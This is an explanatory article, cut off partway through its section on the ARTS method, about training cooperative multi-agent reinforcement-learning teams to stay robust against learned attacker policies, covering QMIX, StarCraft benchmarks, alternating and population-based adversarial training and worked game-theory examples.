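# Training cooperative reinforcement-learning teams against populations of learned attackers

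## Cooperative agents, hostile teammates and the training loop

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to reach a shared goal. Researchers have proposed it for drone groups, vehicle teams and energy management, and they test it largely in simulated games. The agents often learn to work together very well, but they can fail badly when just one of them acts wrongly because of a fault or because an intruder has taken it over.

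One defence is to train a second set of policies, the attackers, whose reward goes up when the team does badly, and then train the team to succeed despite them. The *team* is the group of cooperating agents, which some papers call the "ego-system". An *attacker* is any policy, usually a learned one, that benefits from the team's failure. The *victim* is the team member that an attacker controls or disturbs at a given moment.

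### Learning alone and learning together

In reinforcement learning, at each of a series of time steps, an agent observes part of its situation, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into an action. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase the return, which is the sum of future rewards. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ.

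Many methods estimate Q(s, a), the return that follows from taking action a in situation s. After each step, Q-learning moves its old estimate towards a new one, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Once the estimates are good, the agent only has to pick the action with the highest Q.

For several agents with a common goal, the standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It is a tuple ⟨N, S, A, P, Ω, O, R, γ⟩, here in the notation of Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers*:

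- N = {1, …, n} is the set of agents.
- S is the set of states, each a full description of the world at one moment.
- A = A₁ × … × Aₙ is the set of joint actions. A joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) lists one action for every agent.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that joint action a in state s leads to state s′.
- Ω is the set of possible observations, and O(s, i) is what agent i observes in state s.
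- R(s, a) is the reward, a single number that the whole team shares.
- γ is the discount factor.

The agents share a reward, so the problem is cooperative, but it is hard because the observation function does not show any agent the state s. Agent i's policy πᵢ can depend only on its history τᵢ, the observations and actions it has had so far. The aim is to find a joint policy π = (π₁, …, πₙ) that maximises the expected return E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)].

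*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a rough count. With two possible actions, two possible observations and only five time steps, one agent has 2^(2^5) deterministic policies, a little over four billion. The number for the whole team is that figure raised to the power of the number of agents. Exact solutions are therefore infeasible for any interesting problem, and the field relies on approximations.

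The most common approximation uses the fact that training usually happens in a simulator, where the learning algorithm can see the full state and every agent's history and actions. During execution, each agent acts on its own history alone. This is called *centralised training with decentralised execution*. Amato knows of no formal definition, and he counts as centralised training any use of information that the agents will lack during execution. The alternative, in which each agent learns by itself, suffers because the other agents are learning too, so each agent's environment keeps changing.

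Centralised training makes it possible to learn a joint value Q_tot(τ, a), an estimate of how good a joint action is for the team. But the agents cannot use it directly. To find the best joint action, each would need to know what the others are about to do. Value decomposition gets round this by building Q_tot out of individual values Qᵢ(τᵢ, aᵢ), one per agent, in such a way that the individual favourites add up to the joint favourite:

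argmax Q_tot(τ, a) = (argmax Q₁(τ₁, a₁), …, argmax Qₙ(τₙ, aₙ))

Value-Decomposition Networks (VDN) meet this condition in the simplest way, with Q_tot = Q₁ + … + Qₙ. A sum is largest when each of its terms is largest. Suppose one agent rates attacking at 5 and retreating at 3, while its partner rates attacking at 2 and retreating at 4. The best total is 9, when the first agent attacks and the second retreats, so the agents can reach it without communicating if each picks its own highest-rated action.

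Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, observed that a plain sum is stricter than necessary, because it is enough that Q_tot never falls when an individual value rises (∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every i). Their method, QMIX, feeds the individual values through a small mixing network with non-negative weights. Another network sets those weights from the full state, so an agent's value can matter more in some states than in others. Training moves Q_tot towards r + γ max Q_tot(τ′, a′), as in ordinary Q-learning, and backpropagates the error through the mixing network into each Qᵢ. The mixing network is not needed at execution time.

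In QMIX, an agent's ranking of its own actions cannot depend on what its teammates do at that same moment. QMIX therefore cannot represent a situation in which attacking is better than retreating only if the partner attacks too. Rashid and colleagues cite work from 2019 in which this restriction kept QMIX from reaching the optimal policy.

### StarCraft battles as the common test

Most systems that train teams against learned attackers report results on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC). *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced this benchmark, which is built on the strategy game StarCraft II. SMAC keeps only small battles, without the economy or base-building. Each unit on one side is a separate learning agent, and the game's scripted AI controls the other side. An agent sees only within a radius of 9 and can shoot only within a radius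 of 6, so it has to move before it can fire. At each step it moves in one of four directions, attacks a particular enemy or stops (medical units heal instead of attacking). A battle ends when one side is dead or time runs out, and running out of time counts as a defeat. The usual score is the percentage of battles won.

The 2019 suite has 14 maps. The work on learned attackers keeps returning to six, some of which come from an earlier version of the list. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give their make-up:

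| Map | Team | Enemy | Agents in the team | Actions per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 3 Marines | 3 Marines | 3 | 9 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 3 Stalkers | 3 Zealots | 3 | 9 |
| 2s3z | 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | the same | 5 | 11 |
| 8m | 8 Marines | 8 Marines | 8 | 14 |
| 1c3s5z | 1 Colossus, 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | the same | 9 | 15 |
| MMM | 1 Medivac, 2 Marauders, 7 Marines | the same | 10 | 16 |

The reward at each step is the damage the team has dealt, plus 10 for each enemy killed and 200 for winning the battle. Samvelyan and colleagues scale the rewards so that a perfect battle earns about 20. There is no penalty for losing a teammate. An attacker whose reward is the negative of the team's therefore gains from a teammate's death only if it leads the team to deal less damage, kill fewer enemies or lose the battle.

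These maps are easy for a team whose members all cooperate. In the 2019 results, QMIX won 99% of battles on 2s3z and 97% on 1c3s5z, while agents that learned independently won 75% and 21%. A crude script with unlimited sight that sends the whole team at the nearest enemy won 90% and 81%. Six years later, Lee and colleagues measured at least 97.6% for plain QMIX on each of the six maps. So if a trained team starts losing on 2s3z after someone tampers with it, the losses can't be explained by the map's difficulty.

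### What a good team has never met

One bad teammate can do so much harm because each Qᵢ, an estimate of how the battle will go from the current point, was fitted to battles in which everyone else was trying to win. In the SMAC experiments of Samvelyan and colleagues, partners behaved even more as each agent expected, because all agents shared the parameters of one network and differed only in an identity number. To explore, each agent took a random action about 5% of the time during training, but these actions seldom coincided at the moment when they would do the most harm. The team has therefore hardly ever seen a battle in which the medical unit abandons the front line just as the enemy closes in, and its value estimates for that situation are guesses.

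It is also hard for the agents to notice that something is wrong. In SMAC they cannot tell a teammate that is out of sight from one that is dead. The observations in those experiments also left out allied units' last actions, so an agent could detect a teammate's strange behaviour only from that teammate's position and remaining health.

*On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, 2020) was an early demonstration, on StarCraft II, that an attack on a single agent could control the whole team's reward. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues found that plain QMIX won 92.8% of battles on the map 2s3z without interference, but only 26.7% against learned attackers that could change at most eight actions per battle. It still won 78.8% under random interference, so the damage came mostly from the choice of whom to attack and when. On the map MMM,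 the attacker led one of the two Marauders away while the rest of the team kept attacking.

Lee and colleagues ran the same kind of test in 2025 with attackers from the same method, and plain QMIX fell from 98.0% to 54.0% on 2s3z, a milder collapse. The gap between 26.7% and 54.0% is a good reason to compare defences only within one paper, where they all face the same attackers.

Papers mean different things by "hostile teammate". In some, an attacker takes over one or more agents for the whole episode, and the best the other agents can do is identify the compromised ones, or at least stop relying on them. This resembles the older problem of ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent must cooperate with unfamiliar teammates, except that those teammates are willing to help.

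In other work, the attacker only forces single actions. The victim picks an action as usual, but the attacker substitutes another, and the game carries out the substitute. At the next step the victim may act normally again, and the attacker may have moved on to another agent. Teammates therefore need to cover for the victim over a step or two and then go back to working with it. Lin and colleagues forced actions indirectly. They first trained a policy to find the action that would hurt the team most, then altered the victim's observations until the victim chose that action itself.

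A third group of papers corrupts the messages agents send to one another rather than their actions. Each agent still does what it thinks best, but on false information, and the defence is to weigh what others report against the agent's own observations. *SMACv2* (2022) notes that standard SMAC gives units no explicit way to communicate during a battle. Testing attacks on messages therefore requires an added communication channel or a different benchmark.

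### Training against an attacker

Write ν for the attacker's policy. At each step the team chooses a joint action a, the attacker turns it into â (which may be the same as a), and the world responds to â. The team wants a policy that does well even against the attacker that hurts it most:

max_π min_ν J(π, ν), where J(π, ν) = E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, âₜ)]

The inner minimum is the lowest return that any attacker can force on a candidate team π, and the outer maximum selects the team whose lowest return is highest. The attacker's reward is −R, so the game is zero-sum.

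Taken literally, this would mean training a new attacker to optimality against every team considered. The equilibrium is also hard to find directly with neural networks, because the objective is not convex-concave. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) gives this as the reason for the usual compromise, *alternating training*, which trains one side while holding the other fixed.

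Before the first round it helps to have a team that can already win. Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, found that when the adversary joined at the very start, the agent in training could not obtain any reward at all, so they let it learn basic skills first. Lee and colleagues do much the same: their teams get a million steps of ordinary QMIX before three million steps of training under attack. One round, on 2s3z say, then goes like this:

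1. Freeze the team and let the attacker play a batch of battles against it. At each step the five agents choose their actions, and the attacker lets them stand or replaces one. The game runs the result and returns R, and the attacker's log records −R.
2. Update the attacker from that log, play more battles, and update again. Given enough updates it approaches a *best response*, the policy that scores highest against this particular frozen team. It may have found, for instance, that pulling a Stalker out of line just as the fighting starts loses the most battles.
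3. Freeze the attacker and play again. The attacks continue, but now the team does the learning, through the same Q_tot update as before. Its estimates come to cover battles in which a Stalker goes missing at the start.
4. Stop when the team has improved, and return to the first step with the new team, on which the old trick no longer works so well.

Freezing one side gives the other a fixed environment to learn in. For attacks that force agents' actions, Yuan and colleagues prove that a team facing a fixed attacker has an ordinary Dec-POMDP to solve, so QMIX or any similar algorithm applies without change.

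This form of the loop goes back to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL; Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017), which trained single simulated robots. An adversary pushes on the robot's body, for example on the foot of a one-legged hopper, while the robot, the "protagonist", learns to keep going. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each task from different random starts, with and without the adversary. On four locomotion tasks, the adversarially trained policies had higher average reward even when no adversary was present, and they coped better with changed mass, changed friction and newly trained adversaries. The best individual policies were closer. The best adversarially trained policy scored clearly higher on two tasks (5,444 against 5,093 on HalfCheetah, and 5,854 against 5,418 on Walker2d) and about 1% lower on the other two. Later work on teams uses RARL as a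 baseline, where the name means a team that trains in alternation against one learned attacker.

The 2017 paper listed improved training stability among its results, but later studies have questioned whether the loop is stable. *UACER* (2025) identifies the alternation itself as a source of instability. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues that RARL can be unstable and slow to converge even on linear-quadratic problems, which are among the simplest control problems. Engineers still use the alternating scheme, and *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) trains a flight controller with it. A more specific worry for teams is cycling, in which each side responds only to the other's latest strategy and both keep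 returning to earlier ones.

The loop also needs an attacker of the right strength. If the attacker could force every agent's action at every step, â would not depend on a, J(π, ν) would be the same for every π, and the team would have nothing to learn. Pinto and colleagues report that, for their robots, an adversary with no force gives ordinary training, while one with unlimited force can always prevent the task, and learning becomes unstable well before that extreme. They therefore cap the size of the push. Yuan and colleagues cap the number of forced actions in an episode at K, the *attack budget*.

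The best cap has to be found by experiment. In Lee and colleagues' method, an attack on one agent leads to attacks on several of its teammates in the following steps. On 8m, which has eight Marines, they varied how many teammates the attacker could hit in these follow-up attacks. A limit of three produced the most robust team. Lower limits produced less robust teams, and learning deteriorated with a limit of four.

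## Why one attacker is not enough: cycling and the first adversary populations

An attack budget keeps an attacker from becoming too strong. But alternating training can fail even when the attacker's strength is right, because in each round the team learns to beat only the attacker it currently faces. A game small enough to solve by hand shows the problem.

### A game of guarding and guessing

A team has a left member and a right member, and an attacker will take over one of them. The team has to choose its plan before it knows which. It can guard against trouble on the left, guard against trouble on the right, or spread out and cope moderately well with either. The team wins this share of its battles:

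| Team's plan | Attacker takes the left member | Attacker takes the right member |
|---|---|---|
| Guard left | 90% | 30% |
| Guard right | 30% | 90% |
| Spread out | 65% | 65% |

Suppose that alternating training begins with an attacker that always takes the left member:

1. The team learns while the attacker stays frozen. Guarding left wins 90%, spreading 65% and guarding right 30%, so the team guards left.
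2. The attacker learns while the team stays frozen. Taking the right member cuts the team's wins from 90% to 30%, so the attacker switches to the right.
3. The team now does best by guarding right, which again wins 90%.
4. The attacker switches back to the left, and everything is as it was at the start.

Longer training doesn't help, because each side already finds its exact best response every time. The team never spreads out, because the correct guard against any single attacker wins 90% of the time.

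Yet spreading solves the max-min objective that the training is supposed to pursue. The worst attacker limits the team to a 30% win rate under either guard plan, but only to 65% if the team spreads. Alternating training misses this because it holds the attacker fixed while the team chooses, so it never works out the worst case for each plan. A guard plan therefore appears to win 90% of the time, even though it wins only 30% against the other attack.

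Suppose the team now trains against two attackers, one that targets the left member and one that targets the right, and faces one of them at random in each battle. Guarding either side wins (90 + 30)/2 = 60% of battles and spreading wins 65%, so the team spreads.

Spreading is the best defense when the team meets the left attacker in between about 42% and 58% of battles. Let p be that share. Guarding left wins 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.6p of all battles, and guarding right wins 0.9 − 0.6p. Guarding left beats spreading's win rate of 0.65 when p is above 7/12, and guarding right beats it when p is below 5/12.

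p can easily fall outside that range. Two copies of the left attacker make p equal to 1, so the team guards left, both copies learn to attack the right member, and the cycle resumes. Three attackers that the team meets equally often cannot put p in that range, because p can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The number of attackers therefore matters less than what they do and how often the team meets each one.

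The attackers' rewards also do little to keep them different from each other. Once the team spreads out, each attacker does equally well whichever member it attacks, so both may drift to the same side. If the team guards left for a while during training, both attackers gain by going right.

### Single policies and mixtures

Game theorists describe a stable outcome as a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. In a pure equilibrium each player uses one fixed strategy, while in a mixed equilibrium players may choose at random among several strategies with set probabilities. The guarding game has no pure equilibrium, because in each of the six cells of its table one side gains by switching. It has mixed equilibria in which the team spreads out and the attacker takes the left member with a probability between 5/12 and 7/12.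 Only the attacker has to randomise in this game, whereas both players have to in rock-paper-scissors.

*A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that Nash proved every game with finitely many players and strategies has a mixed equilibrium, and that pure strategies may be predictable and exploitable. For games with a continuous range of strategies, *Finding mixed-strategy equilibria of continuous-action games without gradients using randomized policy networks* (2022) gives the standard result that a mixed equilibrium exists if each player's strategy set is compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and the payoffs are continuous. The usual guarantee of a pure equilibrium also needs convex strategy sets and payoffs that are quasi-concave in each player's own strategy, which rules out separate peaks with a dip between them. We can't expect a neural network's return to be quasi-concave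 in its weights.

The general form of the robust training problem is therefore a search over probability distributions, p over the policies of the agent or team and q over the attackers:

max_p min_q E[J(π, ν)], with π drawn from p and ν drawn from q

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues point out in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) that most earlier work replaced this with max_π min_ν J(π, ν), one policy against one attacker, although that game need not have a pure equilibrium. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues had made the same criticism some months earlier in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (2020).

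Kamalaruban and colleagues also found that training can stop in the wrong place instead of cycling. In one of their examples, each player chooses a single number, and the payoff is f(θ, ω) = θ²ω² − θω, which the θ player tries to maximize and the ω player to minimize. The equilibrium is at (0, 0), but the gradient is also zero for both players wherever θω = ½. With ω fixed at 1, for instance, f = θ² − θ is lowest at θ = ½, so the θ player is stuck at its worst choice. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient training ends up on this curve whenever it starts with θω above ½. To address this, they add random noise to the updates, so that training samples from a distribution of policies. They claim only that this makes training more stable, and leave open whether a mixed equilibrium is a better goal in itself.

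Whether mixtures are necessary also depends on what the attacker can do. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, compare two attacks on a single agent that sees the full state. In the first, a random draw decides at each step whether the agent's action or the attacker's is executed. They prove that the agent always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. In the second, the executed action is a weighted average, (1 − α)a + αā, where a is the agent's action, ā the attacker's, and α the attacker's strength. They prove that the best policy against this attack may have to be random.

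This is because the coin toss makes only one action count at each step, either the agent's or the attacker's, so the agent gains nothing by guessing what the attacker will pick at that step. When the attacker instead adds a disturbance, the outcome depends on both choices together, as it does in the guarding game. An attacker that chooses which teammate to take over creates the same kind of guessing problem if the team has to commit first, so the coin-toss result does not settle the question for teams.

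Direct evidence of cycling in large systems is harder to obtain than the theory suggests. Hemberg, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*, evolved controllers for an attacking and a defending team in a simulated computer network. When only one side evolved, its performance peaked higher and lasted longer. When both evolved, both sides' scores fluctuated and their best results were worse. This is consistent with each side chasing the other, but scores can also fluctuate just because the opponent has changed, without either side returning to an old strategy. Each side had a population of ten controllers that played every controller on the other side, so having several opponents did not in itself remove the fluctuations.

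### Answering a growing set of past opponents

One remedy for cycling is to keep old opponents and train against them as well as the newest. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces this idea to two research communities. Researchers who evolved competing populations of programs ran into cycles and into forgetting, where a population loses a trait that later becomes useful again, so they built archives of past strategies. In the planning community, McMahan and colleagues treated robust planning as a zero-sum game in 2003 and solved it with an algorithm they called double oracle.

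Double oracle gives each side a short list of policies. It finds an equilibrium of the small game in which only the listed policies are allowed. Each side then looks through *all* its policies, including unlisted ones, for a best response to the other side's equilibrium mix, and adds it to its list. When neither side finds anything new to add, the equilibrium of the small game is also an equilibrium of the full game, because no unlisted policy would do better. In the guarding game it runs like this:

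| Round | Team's list | Attacker's list | Equilibrium of the small game | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | guard left | left | guard left against left (90%) | attacker adds right |
| 2 | guard left | left, right | guard left against right (30%) | team adds guard right |
| 3 | guard left, guard right | left, right | both sides mix evenly (60%) | team adds spread out |
| 4 | all three plans | left, right | spread out against a mix (65%) | none |

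The team discovers spreading in the third round, when it first has to respond to a mix of attackers. By then the algorithm has listed every policy in the game. Double oracle also has to list every policy in rock-paper-scissors, but *Self-Play PSRO* (2022) reports that in many games it stops before listing them all.

Nobody can list all the policies of a neural network or compute an exact best response to one. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) therefore replaced the exact search with reinforcement learning in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, calling the method *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO). PSRO keeps a set of trained policies for each side and a table of the simulated results of every pairing. It uses the table to calculate a probability for each stored policy. Each side then trains a new policy against opponents drawn with those probabilities.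 As in alternating training, the opponents stay fixed while the new policy learns. PSRO then adds the new policies to the sets, runs simulations to fill in the missing table entries, and starts the next round.

Several older methods correspond to particular choices of these probabilities. Putting all the weight on the newest opponent gives iterated best response, which is roughly what alternating training does. Weighting every past opponent equally gives fictitious play, a method from the 1950s. Weighting opponents by their equilibrium probabilities gives double oracle.

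Training against all past opponents with equal weights already helps in the guarding game. After meeting the left attacker and then the right one, the team trains against an even mix of the two and learns to spread out. But the attacker then trains against one guard-left team and one spread team, and its best response is still to take the right member. This lowers the left attacker's share of the history to 1/3, and the team switches from spreading out to guarding right. Fictitious play, which uses these equal weights, settles down only in the long-run average, whereas double oracle chooses the weights so that neither side can exploit them.

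Equilibrium weights can give some stored opponents a probability of zero. Lanctot and colleagues warn that a policy trained with these weights may not cope with situations that no equilibrium policy reaches, so they give every stored policy at least a small probability. The larger obstacle is that each round requires new training runs. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) notes that these runs need a great deal of data and may still not find a good best response.

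This last problem affects how to read any robustness result. These methods are evaluated by *exploitability*, the total the two sides could gain if each switched to its best response. Bighashdel and colleagues point out that an approximate best response gives only a lower bound on the possible gain. If a newly trained attacker fails to hurt a team, a stronger one might still succeed.

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, used PSRO to make single simulated robots robust. They limited both the size of the attacker's disturbance and how much it could change between steps, since real wind seldom reverses from one moment to the next. They then trained new attackers from scratch against the finished robots on five walking and running tasks, and report that their method withstood attacks better than earlier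 methods, both with and without the second limit. Their convergence proof covers problems with a fixed number of discrete actions, but the robots' actions were continuous.

Storing past behavior inside a single attacker takes fewer resources. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes how neural fictitious self-play does this. The attacker has one network that learns the best response and another that imitates the average of its past best responses, and it plays a weighted mixture of the two. According to the survey, this reduces cycling, and in 2018 researchers combined it with RARL, the single-attacker loop, for driving.

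### Robustness via Adversary Populations

Vinitsky and colleagues chose a simpler approach than PSRO, with no table of results and no store of past policies. Their method, Robustness via Adversary Populations (RAP), trains m attackers at the same time and picks one of them at random, with equal probability, for each episode. In the notation used so far, the objective is:

max_π min_{ν₁, …, νₘ} (1/m) Σᵢ J(π, νᵢ)

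The agent maximises its average return over the attackers. Each attacker appears in only one term of the sum, so it tries to minimise the agent's return in its own episodes. With m = 1 this is the usual game against one attacker. Instead of alternating, RAP also updates the agent and all the attackers after each batch of episodes, training each attacker only on the episodes in which it took part.

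Vinitsky and colleagues explain the idea with a robot that is learning to walk east while an attacker produces wind from the north or the south. If the attacker always blows from the north in a given state, the robot learns to push back against it and may become unstable once the wind is gone. The usual kind of random attacker, which draws a new action at every step, doesn't solve this. With little randomness the robot can still counteract the wind, and with a lot the gusts cancel out on average. The robot needs to prepare for a strong wind that blows steadily from the north in some episodes and steadily from the south in others. RAP can produce this with two attackers by picking one of them at the start of each episode.

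The robot must then face attackers that actually push it from different directions. RAP's reward has no term for diversity, so RAP relies on different random starting weights and noisy gradient estimates to make the attackers differ. Vinitsky and colleagues argue that if the agent adapts too closely to one attacker, another can profit from attacking in a different way. They expect the attackers to be identical if the agent has only one weakness and to diversify if it has several. Only part of this argument holds in the guarding game. When the team guards left, every attacker is rewarded for going right, so this reward doesn't make the attackers differ from one another.

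### What the RAP experiments found

The experiments used three simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Half-Cheetah and the four-legged Ant. The attacker added an action between −0.25 and 0.25 to the robot's own action, which ranged from −1 to 1. Vinitsky and colleagues trained populations of one, three and five attackers, and repeated each training run with ten random seeds.

They chose their training settings by the average reward on a validation set of robots with altered mass and friction. They did not use the reward the robot earned against its attackers, because a high reward may only mean that the attackers are weak. They then tested the final policies on eight further combinations, with high friction on some body parts and low friction on others.

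To find out whether new attackers could exploit the robots, they swapped attackers between training runs. A robot trained against one attacker did well against that attacker and far worse against the attacker from any other run, although all these attackers had the same powers. Robots trained against three attackers generally held up whichever run the attackers came from. This is good evidence that the single-attacker robots had overfitted. It is weaker evidence that the others were safe, since the swapped attackers had learned to beat a different robot. Vinitsky and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that attackers from a population are just weaker, and answer it with the results on altered robots, where no attacker is present:

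| Average reward | No attacker | 1 attacker | 3 attackers | 5 attackers | Random mass and friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, validation | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 | 2,662 |
| Hopper, test | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-Cheetah, validation | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 | 3,864 |
| Half-Cheetah, test | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant, validation | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 | 6,743 |
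| Ant, test | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

The last column is domain randomisation, which trains the robot on randomly varied masses and frictions without any attacker. It had an unusual advantage because its training variations came from the same ranges as the validation set.

On Hopper, training against three attackers gave 75% more reward on the test set than training against one. The average reward was above 2,000 on five of the eight tests, compared with about 1,200 for the single attacker, but on the other three neither method did much better than training with no attacker. On Half-Cheetah, five attackers gave a 13% gain, but the spread between seeds on individual tests was often larger than that. On Ant, five attackers did no better than one on the test set. So the evidence that training against a population makes a robot more robust than training against a single attacker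 comes mostly from Hopper.

Larger populations brought diminishing returns. Vinitsky and colleagues tried up to eleven attackers on Hopper, the limit of their machines' memory. Test reward rose up to three attackers and then generally fell. They kept total training constant, so each of eleven attackers learned from about a quarter as many episodes as in a population of three. They suspect that reward fell because the agent was practising against poorly trained attackers, but they did not test this separately. Five years later, *DiffFP* (2025) listed similar difficulties for population methods in general: extra computation, sensitivity to how the attackers are tuned, diminishing returns with size, and under-trained policies, because each best response gets only limited training.

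Vinitsky and colleagues say they lack a convincing theory of why several attackers help. The population might approximate a mixed equilibrium, as the wind example suggests, or just make it more likely that at least one attacker is strong. To help separate these explanations, they propose testing a single attacker with a source of randomness in its input. Such an attacker could represent a mixture by itself, so if it made the population unnecessary, the mixture would be the likely reason for RAP's success.

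### Averaging over the worst attackers only

RAP gives every attacker the same weight, including those the agent already beats easily. Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, argue that this gives the worst case too little weight. But training against only the worst attacker can make the agent too cautious if that attacker represents something very unlikely. They instead average over the k attackers, out of m, that currently do the most damage. RAP is the special case k = m, and k = 1 uses only the worst attacker. Their experiments used m = 10 and k = 3.

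Suppose the guarding game has three attackers, two that go left and one that goes right. Averaged over all three, guarding left wins (90 + 90 + 30)/3 = 70% of the time and spreading out wins 65%, so guarding left scores higher under RAP's objective. Averaged over each plan's worst two attackers, guarding left wins only (90 + 30)/2 = 60%, guarding right 30% and spreading out still 65%, so spreading out is best despite the duplicate left attacker.

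In each iteration, the method measures how the agent does against all ten attackers and updates only the three that the agent does worst against. It then measures again and trains the agent against the three that are now worst for it. Updating all ten attackers instead lowered the agent's normalised score on Hopper against a newly trained attacker from 0.84 to 0.63. Updating only three may work better because the other seven keep their old behaviour, so the population retains attacks that the agent currently handles well. Dong and colleagues do not test this explanation.

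Their evaluation is stricter than the swap test. For each finished agent they froze its policy and trained a new attacker specifically against it, with ten random seeds. They ran everything with two reinforcement learning algorithms, TRPO and PPO, and the normalised returns under these attacks were:

| Task and algorithm | 1 attacker (RARL) | 10 attackers, average of all (RAP) | 10 attackers, worst 3 |
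|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TRPO | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Half-Cheetah, TRPO | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Walker2d, TRPO | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Hopper, PPO | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Half-Cheetah, PPO | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

Averaging over the worst three did best in five of the six comparisons and tied with the single attacker in the other. The evidence that RAP beats a single attacker is much weaker. RAP was clearly better only on Hopper with TRPO. On Hopper with PPO, the algorithm Vinitsky and colleagues had used, the single attacker did considerably better.

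The comparison is not quite fair to RAP. Dong and colleagues gave it ten attackers, although Vinitsky and colleagues had found that three worked best on Hopper. Dong and colleagues also used a different attack, following RARL in letting the attacker push on chosen points of the body. Vinitsky and colleagues had already suggested that this hand-picked form of attack might explain why single attackers worked better in the RARL experiments than in theirs. The benefit of a population therefore seems to depend on the form of attack and the training algorithm as well as the number of attackers.

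Research on single robots has since moved in other directions too, but has kept the stricter kind of test. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* also evaluates each frozen agent against a new attacker. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) trains no attacker networks. It estimates the worst case under disturbed observations from the episodes that ordinary training already collects, and uses a large population of attack configurations only for testing. Work on teams kept the learned attackers and used RAP as one of its baselines on StarCraft maps.

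Dong and colleagues explain the benefit of several attackers differently from the wind example. They prove that if the agent maximises its return against the strongest member of a population of learning attackers, the solutions are the same as with one attacker. In their view, several attackers help by improving the search for a strong attack. A single attacker that learns by gradient descent can get stuck at a mediocre attack, but with several, one is more likely to come close to the strongest possible attack. For example, if one in twenty randomly chosen attackers is close enough, 59 independent draws have a 95% chance of including at least one.

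Dong and colleagues also prove a theorem about a fixed set of attackers that all differ from one another by at least ε, where no further attacker that different can be added. The worst attacker in such a set is within ε of the worst possible one. They conclude that the number of attackers required is modest, about 1/ε, but the theorem gives this figure as a minimum size for the set, so it does not establish that so few are enough. They also could not build such a set, because it is hard to check, even for a single pair of attackers, whether any agent's return differs by more than ε between the two. Instead, they let the attackers learn from random starting points, as RAP does, and their reward, like RAP's, does nothing to stop two attackers from becoming the same.

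## Antagonists inside the team: ARTS and RADAR

The attackers in the robot experiments pushed on a robot from outside. In a team, attackers can instead replace some members for a whole episode. Phan, Gabor and colleagues (2020) built the Antagonist-Ratio Training Scheme (ARTS) on this idea in *Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*. They wanted distributed systems such as factories to keep working when some agents fail because of hardware faults, software faults or malicious attacks.

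ARTS gives every agent two policies, a *protagonist* policy that does the team's task and an *antagonist* policy that tries to undermine it. Before each episode, ARTS randomly chooses which agents will use their antagonist policies for the whole episode. The *antagonist ratio*, R_ant = N_ant / N, is the fraction of agents chosen, so a ratio of 0.5 in a team of eight gives four antagonists. Each protagonist receives the team's reward r and each antagonist receives −r, so agents cooperate within each side while the two sides play a zero-sum game.

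At that ratio, each of the eight agents could meet 35 different sets of four antagonists. In a team of sixteen, each agent could meet 6,435 sets, too many to train a separate group of attackers for each. ARTS trains only 2N policies and relies on the random draw, and on the networks' ability to generalise, to cover the combinations.

The antagonists can tell which agents are on their side, but the protagonists cannot. Phan and colleagues chose this design so that protagonists would not learn to trust each other blindly.

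### How ARTS trains both sides

ARTS does not alternate between the two sides as RARL does. It updates both after every episode:

1. Draw N · R_ant agents at random and give them their antagonist policies. The others use their protagonist policies.
2. Play one episode and store every step in a buffer of past experience.
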